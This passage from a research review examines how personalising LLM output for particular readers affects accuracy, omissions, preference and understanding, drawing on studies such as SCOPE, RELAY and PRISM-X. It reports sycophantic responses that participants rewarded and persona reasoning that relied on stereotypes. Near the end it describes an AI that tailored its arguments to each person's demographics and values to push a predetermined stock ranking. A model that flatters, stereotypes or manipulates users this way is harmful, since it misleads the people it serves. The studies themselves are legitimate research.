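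Personalisation also worsened some of the general scores. Without a reader profile, FRAME's median hallucination score was 1 on both datasets. With role-playing, it rose to 3 on QMSum and 2 on FAME. With SCOPE, it rose to 2 on QMSum and stayed at 1 on FAME. Kirstein and colleagues nonetheless describe the scores with and without personalisation as close. The median omission score on QMSum also rose from 1 to 2 with either method. Some of that increase may be appropriate, since a summary for one reader should leave out what only other readers need.

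SCOPE's effect could also depend on how many facts it lets through. In another test on general summaries, Kirstein and colleagues changed the importance scores a fact needed to enter the summary. Both stricter and looser cut-offs raised omission from 1 to 4. Kirstein and colleagues don't report how many facts SCOPE and role-playing each kept, so one method may have done better only because it kept a more suitable number.

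### What people preferred

Five people aged 22 to 29 then compared summaries produced by reader-tailoring, role-playing and SCOPE. Kirstein and colleagues gave them 20 sets, each for a different meeting and reader profile, with one summary from each method in random order. Each person rated every summary on the seven criteria and ranked the three in each set. Their ratings agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

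| Median (lower is better) | Reader-tailoring | Role-playing | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Completeness | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Factuality | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Knowledge-level fit | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Priority structuring | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contextual framing | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Kirstein and colleagues report that people rated SCOPE best on five of the seven criteria, but the medians give four, or seven if ties count as wins. SCOPE alone has the highest median on goal alignment, factuality, knowledge-level fit and contextual framing. It ties with role-playing for first on completeness and relevance, and all three methods tie on priority structuring.

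The ranking is stronger evidence for SCOPE. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 0.40. If a share p of them were second place and the rest first, the standard deviation would be

√[p(1 − p)] = 0.40,

which gives p = 0.2. SCOPE would then have come first about 80% of the time. If it sometimes came third, the same standard deviation would imply an even higher share of first places. Reader-tailoring usually came last, despite being more accurate than role-playing. It did much worse on completeness, which may have mattered more to the raters.

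In the other two comparisons, GPT-4o judged its own summaries, which could have biased the results. The human raters found the same trade-off between role-playing and reader-tailoring, but a smaller difference in factuality. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's judging produced the trade-off.

Kirstein and colleagues don't specify whether the SCOPE summaries came from a single prompt or from FRAME, so it is less clear what the raters were comparing. If the summaries came from FRAME, the raters' preference was partly for extracted facts. The raters, like an LLM judge, may also have rewarded SCOPE's remarks about how the content suited the reader.

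None of the three comparisons counted profile hallucinations, so SCOPE's lower hallucination scores apply only to claims about the meeting. Kirstein and colleagues tested SCOPE only with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many newer models reason before answering without being asked, so they might gain less from SCOPE's extra reasoning. The nine questions could still help by directing the models' own reasoning towards the reader.

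### Expert roles

Other research on role prompts mostly concerns the writer's role instead of the reader's. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer as a cardiologist. This research is indirect evidence about role-playing the reader, but it helps show what a role changes in a text.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a short instruction to be an expert, and with a detailed role prompt. For the detailed prompt, a search found candidate roles and another model chose the best match. A fourth version used the search alone and did slightly worse overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

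| Score (higher is better) | No role | Short expert role | Detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The overall averages are almost identical, but the role prompts made answers deeper and less clear. The detailed prompts also made them considerably longer. Answers written with the detailed role scored 0.10 points higher on depth and 0.17 points lower on clarity than those written with the short role. Xiao and colleagues designed the detailed prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of this change comes from following the instructions. An LLM judge may also give longer answers higher depth scores simply because they are longer.

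With the detailed role, the average rose slightly for advice requests, from 4.38 to 4.40, but fell from 4.44 to 4.32 for conceptual questions, such as how interest rates affect inflation. A role can therefore help with one kind of request and harm another. In a meeting summary, the finance manager may appreciate financial vocabulary, but a new colleague with the same job title would struggle with unfamiliar terms.

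In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits from combining an expert role with step-by-step reasoning. They tested 20 mostly small or older models on seven benchmarks and compared this combination with a plain question and with step-by-step reasoning alone. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 23% with reasoning alone to 67% when they added a role.

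Some of that gain may come from how Khan and colleagues scored answers. AQuA-RAT has five options, so 23% is close to guessing, yet without a role the same model solved about 86% of the problems on another mathematics test. Their program picked out the first suitable answer in each response, and it may have misread many responses to the ordinary prompts.

The choice of role also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA-RAT when given whichever of eight roles had worked best for a smaller model on the same benchmark, compared with 80.3% for the plain question. When it chose its own role, it scored only 68.5%, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning alone (67.7%). Accuracy also fell sharply on other tasks, including OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense science, where Phi-4 dropped from 73.2% with a plain question to 40.0% with a role. These results show that a role can help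 with problem solving, but they give little reason to expect that an arbitrary role will.

### Answering as a member of a group

A role-playing model has to decide what somebody else would find important. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this task in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*. They asked three models to label 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and to pick out the words that justified each label. They then compared those words with the ones that people had marked.

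Each prompt described a persona by a single attribute, such as gender, religion or political view. Most of the 21 personas brought Mistral Medium's labels closer to human judgments. Every persona made Qwen3-32B's labels worse, while GPT-OSS-120B's changed little. With personas, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B generally selected worse words as evidence for their labels, even where the labels improved. Meeting summaries depend heavily on this kind of selection.

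GPT-OSS-120B gave similar labels whichever persona it was assigned, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.81 or more between personas in the same category. Where the labels differed, some of the model's reasoning relied on stereotypes.

For two other tasks, common-sense reasoning and judging the sentiment of film reviews, Yang and colleagues had annotations from real people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group barely improved its match with that group's labels. For older African American annotators, a matching persona made Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B less accurate.

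One result from Yang and colleagues supports SCOPE's approach. Their prompts told the model to think step by step in character, and performance fell when they removed that instruction, especially in word choice. Explicit reasoning may therefore improve selection, although this test doesn't show that questions about the reader work better than general reasoning.

### Rewriting one text for different readers

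Tailoring text to readers has its own selection problem, which is easier to measure when several audiences receive versions of the same text. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, had four models rewrite 12 news articles for five audiences, including young people, older radio listeners and specialists. The articles came from Germany, Australia and China and were rewritten in their original languages. A researcher and a journalist had identified 31 facts that any reader would need, two to four per article.

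Nearly all the versions preserved the article's main idea, but they kept only 71% to 80% of the essential facts on average, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to change only the form and preserve the facts, attributions and degree of certainty. This raised retention by 3 to 9 percentage points, but even the best model lost about 17% of the essential facts.

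To measure how much two versions differed, they used the Jaccard distance:

D(A, B) = 1 − |K_A ∩ K_B| / |K_A ∪ K_B|,

where K_A and K_B are the sets of essential facts in versions A and B. If one version keeps three facts and the other keeps two of the same three, the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The average distance between audiences ranged from 0.21 to 0.29. In one pair, both versions described a German plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. The version for people learning German mentioned that safety requirements would remain in force, but the version for young people left this out.

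Yu and colleagues didn't produce a version for a general reader, so their results don't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of shortening an article to 120–180 words. They also generated only one version for each combination of model, article, audience and prompt, and a second attempt might have differed from the first almost as much as versions for different audiences did from each other. The tool that checked for each fact agreed with human decisions 91% of the time, but it may have missed some facts in simplified wording. Even so, the loss of essential facts is consistent with the very poor completeness scores for reader-tailoring in Kirstein and colleagues' tests.

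Splitting a rewrite into steps could make such losses easier to find. *Mapping Personas to Text Transformations* (Sillano, De Russis and colleagues) proposes a separate, named edit for each part of the reader's profile. For example, one edit might simplify the vocabulary for a reader with no knowledge of the subject, and another might shorten sentences for a reader who struggles with complex ones. A writer could then accept or reject each edit separately.

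They illustrate this with GPT-5.4 and a sentence about the second law of thermodynamics, but report no measured results. The first edit, for a 16-year-old with no background in physics, changes "isolated system" to "closed system". A closed system can still exchange heat with its surroundings, so its entropy can decrease, as it does when a sealed bottle of water freezes. The change makes the sentence false, and none of the four later edits fixes it, although one is supposed to restore precise terms. Another, which should only split the sentence, also replaces "processes that cannot be undone" with "irreversible processes", which reverses some of the simplification.

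In this example, a reviewer can trace the error to one edit, but naming an edit doesn't ensure that the model makes only that change or that the result is correct.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) protects the content much as Pref-Aligner does, by answering first and personalising afterwards. A model removes demographic details from the question unless they are essential, then answers the edited question. A final prompt gives the model the user's identity and tells it to adjust only the presentation of the answer. But Yu and colleagues found that models did not fully follow a similar instruction, so the result would still need a check for lost facts. Like Pref-Aligner, the method wouldn't suit readers who need different facts.

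### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether SCOPE's questions help, researchers would need to give every method the same reader profile and extracted facts. The summaries should actually be equally long, which a shared word limit doesn't guarantee. Each method should also select the same number of facts and have a similar amount of reasoning. The role-playing and reader-tailoring prompts could include a general instruction to consider which facts matter, with about as many tokens as SCOPE uses for its nine questions.

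The test should also separate the model's viewpoint from the questions, since SCOPE combines role-playing with structured reasoning. This requires four versions: the model writes either for the reader or as the reader, and reasons either freely or by answering the nine questions. If S is the average error score, the benefit of the questions is

½ · [(S_for, free − S_for, questions) + (S_as, free − S_as, questions)].

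If the questions lowered the score from 3.0 to 2.4 when the model wrote for the reader, and from 2.8 to 2.6 when it wrote as the reader, their average benefit would be ½ · (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4. The larger benefit in the first case would also suggest that the questions work better without role-playing, a combination that Kirstein and colleagues didn't test.

A fifth version without any profile would show whether personalisation was worth the loss of accuracy. The scoring should count unsupported claims about the reader and compare the selected facts with a list of what actual readers needed. A judge from a different model family would reduce the risk that the writer and judge share stereotypes.

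Such a test wouldn't need to be very large. If the difference between two methods varies from meeting to meeting with a standard deviation of 0.8, then 50 meetings give a standard error of 0.8/√50, or about 0.11, which is precise enough to detect a half-point difference. Kirstein and colleagues already have scores for 100 meetings, so publishing the average difference between SCOPE and role-playing on the same meetings would show much more clearly how large SCOPE's advantage is when both methods start from extracted facts.

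## What personalised text does for real readers

The five people who preferred SCOPE's meeting summaries were judging on behalf of other readers, so studies in which people read text fitted to themselves are better evidence of what personalisation is worth. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 adults with no medical training on summaries of health research. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension when a model had fitted the summary to their own questions, compared with 9.03 when experts had written it.

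### Better understanding, with several possible causes

Each participant read six summaries of research reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, for a total of 300 reader-summary pairs. Experts wrote the first three summaries. For each of the other three, the participant first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract. A model then wrote a new summary of the abstract, using the conversation to identify what needed explaining.

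Comprehension rose by an average of 0.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.39. It improved for 27 participants and fell for 13, mostly by a single point. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The largest gains were for explaining unfamiliar concepts (0.45) and for focusing on what mattered to the reader (0.38). But these ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension, so they are a poor guide to how well a reader understood a summary.

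The personalised summaries drew on the conversation rather than a reader profile, so a profile can't explain the gain. Asking questions may have taught participants something before they read the summary. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and always came second, when participants had more practice. Scores didn't rise steadily within either set of three, which makes practice a less likely explanation, but Chan and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out.

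A bigger problem is that the published prompt for the personalised summaries includes the comprehension questions, with instructions to supply whatever a careful reader would need to work out every correct answer and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The questions were meant to be answerable from the expert summaries too, but the experts wrote those before the questions existed. Only the model could write for the test, which could account for much of the gain. In a fairer comparison, everyone would question the chatbot, and half would then get a general summary from a model that hadn't seen the test.

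The conversations sometimes did harm. One participant read about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review, which had found little or no effect. Only five participants lost more than one point, and they had averaged about 11 out of 12 on the expert summaries, so some decline was likely anyway.

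### Structured attributes or a first-person story?

Chan and colleagues tested reader profiles separately, using automatic scores instead of readers. Five models wrote summaries for the participants using their survey answers about demographics, health knowledge, interests and use of AI. One prompt listed this information as structured attributes, and another gave it as a short first-person story written by GPT-5.2. Prompts that used retrieval added one or two abstracts that the same participant, or participants with similar profiles, had read, along with the help those readers had wanted.

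The table averages the results over the five models. Reading-level mismatch is the difference, in US school grades, between the summary and health websites the participant had used. The third column shows how fully the summary answered the participant's questions about the abstract. The model hadn't seen those questions, so this measures how well the profile predicts what someone wants to know. "Faithful" refers to claims that restate the abstract, and "supported" refers to explanations the model added, which the judge compared with five passages from a database of medical papers.

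| Information about the reader | Reading-level mismatch | Questions answered | Faithful | Supported | Reinforced bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 38% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| Structured attributes | 2.9 | 42% | 93% | 51% | 0.3% |
| First-person story | 2.7 | 43% | 91% | 54% | 1.6% |
| Same reader, one abstract | 2.9 | 41% | 93% | 54% | 0% |
| Same reader, two abstracts | 3.0 | 40% | 93% | 53% | 0% |
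| One similar reader | 2.9 | 40% | 93% | 55% | 0.1% |
| Two similar readers | 3.2 | 37% | 83% | 51% | 0% |

Every kind of information brought the reading level closer to the participant's, and all but one helped the models answer slightly more questions. The share of supported explanations fell in every case. The prompts may account for some of this drop, because the general prompt tells the model to use only the abstract and the profile prompts don't. An explanation can also be true even if the five medical passages don't support it. Using two similar readers gave the worst results, mainly because Mistral 7B's faithfulness dropped from 94.3% to 57.5%.

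The next table gives the results for each model with no profile, with structured attributes and with the story, in that order.

| Model | Questions answered (%) | Faithful (%) | Supported (%) | Reinforced bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 / 39.7 / 37.9 | 95.2 / 94.0 / 91.8 | 67.1 / 51.5 / 58.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 / 56.4 / 55.7 | 97.6 / 95.2 / 92.3 | 64.2 / 50.9 / 48.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
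| MedGemma 27B | 36.7 / 41.2 / 42.2 | 96.4 / 93.5 / 92.3 | 60.6 / 50.5 / 58.9 | 0 / 0 / 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2 / 34.4 / 37.9 | 94.3 / 93.8 / 93.0 | 62.8 / 55.0 / 53.0 | 0 / 1.5 / 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.1 / 40.0 / 40.7 | 91.9 / 86.5 / 86.4 | 59.6 / 45.6 / 53.4 | 0 / 0 / 6.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained the most from a profile, and Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing in questions answered while losing accuracy.

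Chan and colleagues conclude that structured attributes offer the best balance of personalisation and safety, but the advantage is narrow. Attributes produced more faithful text in all five models, by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The story did slightly better on average for reading level, writing style and questions answered, and its added explanations were better supported in three of the five models.

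The argument for attributes therefore depends mostly on bias, meaning that a summary introduces or strengthens a prejudiced view of a protected group. Chan and colleagues report that the story multiplied the odds of bias by about 31 in the models where any occurred. The published rates imply a factor of about six, if each model wrote equal numbers of summaries with both kinds of profile. Nearly all of the difference in bias between the two kinds comes from Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.2, which judged the summaries, agreed with the majority of medical annotators on only 60% of the ones they checked for bias.

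The story profile could also contain guesses before any summary was written, because GPT-5.2's instructions for writing the story allowed "gentle, high-level inferences" about personality, habits and attitudes. The next model could not tell these guesses from survey answers. This is a practical reason to prefer the attribute profile, even though the two profiles scored almost the same.

### Five days of relationship advice

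In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at effects that build up over time. They had 992 people talk to a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, about topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. A randomly chosen third used a model without memory. For another third, the model received a summary of their earlier sessions. For the rest, it received a summary of their answers to a long survey about their personality, values, work and recent life events.

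Akbulut and colleagues report that they told the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further. The published prompt for summarising the survey forbids guessing sensitive attributes, but the prompts for the conversations contain no such rule. The study didn't count invented claims about participants, so its results concern personalisation that was meant to stick to the facts.

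On a seven-point scale of how personalised the model seemed, the memory group rated it 0.80 points higher than the control group did, and the survey group rated it 0.94 points higher. But neither group found it more useful, competent or appropriate than the control group did, or felt closer to it. Ratings of closeness, usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, so without a control group, the effect of familiarity could easily have looked like an effect of personalisation.

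On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know the user too early may feel intrusive. For the memory group, the instructions to personalise are a more likely cause, because its model had no stored memories on the first day and, as the researchers acknowledge, differed from the control only in its prompt. The survey group's gap had shrunk by roughly half by the fifth day.

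Memory seems to have led participants to disclose more personal information. Disclosures increased faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. The difference in average disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

After the study, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group asking human experts for advice, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with survey data feels more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for people.

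The researchers also tested for over-reliance by asking participants for unusual uses of a paperclip and offering them AI suggestions, half of which were impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group. Of the plausible suggestions, the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more on average than the control group, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

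### Which personalised models people prefer

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer models personalised for them. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama side by side without knowing which was which. The researchers had fine-tuned one version on ratings from the whole earlier group, and another on the same ratings with a small learned representation of each person. A third had a profile in its prompt, containing the person's demographics either alone or with a summary of their preferences and past conversations.

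| Version | Chosen after first response | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) | Characters in first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Profile in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Persona injection made the model less popular than having no profile. Participants tended to choose longer responses, and once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile no longer had a significant effect on choices or rankings. That adjustment may hide part of the harm, because the profile itself could be making answers shorter. Personalised answers in the PRISK samples also contained fewer options. The result applies to models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and simple prompts, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better in the strongest models.

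Individual fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. Most of LatentPersonal's gain similarly came from shared training.

Participants also picked the response that felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of trials it was the response they preferred. The version with their actual profile in its prompt seemed personalised less often than the ordinary model, which had no information about them. People may call a response personal when they like it. If so, asking users whether an answer feels personalised is a poor way to find out whether it fits them.

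Preference is also a flawed measure of benefit, because participants rewarded sycophancy. The fine-tuned versions scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point went with a rating 2.25 points higher after adjusting for length and other traits. Participants weren't only responding to flattery, since the increase for specific, concrete answers was more than twice as large, at 4.88 points.

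Participants found personalisation more acceptable when it used explicit input (stated preferences or ratings) than when it relied on demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions, with average scores of 74 and 53 out of 100. This supports asking users directly where possible, although people's stated attitudes may not match what they would accept in a useful product.

### Where simulated users gave different answers

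Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four versions in the same order as people did. When the simulated users judged transcripts of the human conversations instead, they swapped the top two, which were nearly tied.

The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. Given transcripts of a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, it was right 32.3% of the time. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but their highest rating matched their own top-ranked model in 68.8% of trials.

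Some of the simulated preferences depended on the order of the models rather than on the person. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users also favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while topics like abortion and recent news came mainly from people. Simulated users flattered the model more than people did, disclosed more about themselves and often repeated phrases from their profiles.

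In human conversations, a more sycophantic user message tended to get a more sycophantic reply, while in simulated ones the model became slightly less sycophantic. A simulation could therefore miss a problem that grows during a real conversation. This matters for benchmarks such as PRISK and MirageBench, which rely on written personas. The simulation method was basic, so newer simulators may do better.

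### What readers can notice

The finance manager can immediately judge a claim about their own worries, but can't see that the batteries are missing. Readers will therefore probably notice invented traits more often than missing content, which would make preference narrowing harder for them to correct. None of the studies in this section tested this inference. Researchers could test it directly by planting both kinds of error in summaries for the same readers and counting how many of each they find.

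*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic checks, which have no text to verify when a summary omits a fact. Its method instead changes a fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on that fact. But the method requires the source, so a manager who missed the meeting and has only the summary can't use it.

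The closest human evidence is less clear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. An expert who is looking for mistakes may therefore find omissions no harder to catch than factual errors. However, the physicians weren't checking claims about themselves, and they probably knew better than an ordinary reader what each message should contain.

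Readers can check a claim about themselves only if the model states it. *Tailored to you* prompts the model to recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study, rather than say "you like quiet places, so you should visit the library". The recommended wording reads more naturally, but it doesn't show a user who is indifferent to quiet that the model has assumed otherwise. Readers may also accept an invented trait if it is vague or flattering enough.

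Noticing personalisation may not protect readers from its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's demographics and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases. Participants recognised the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. The task had no right answer, so the new rankings weren't necessarily worse. Satisfaction scores alone would not have revealed the change.
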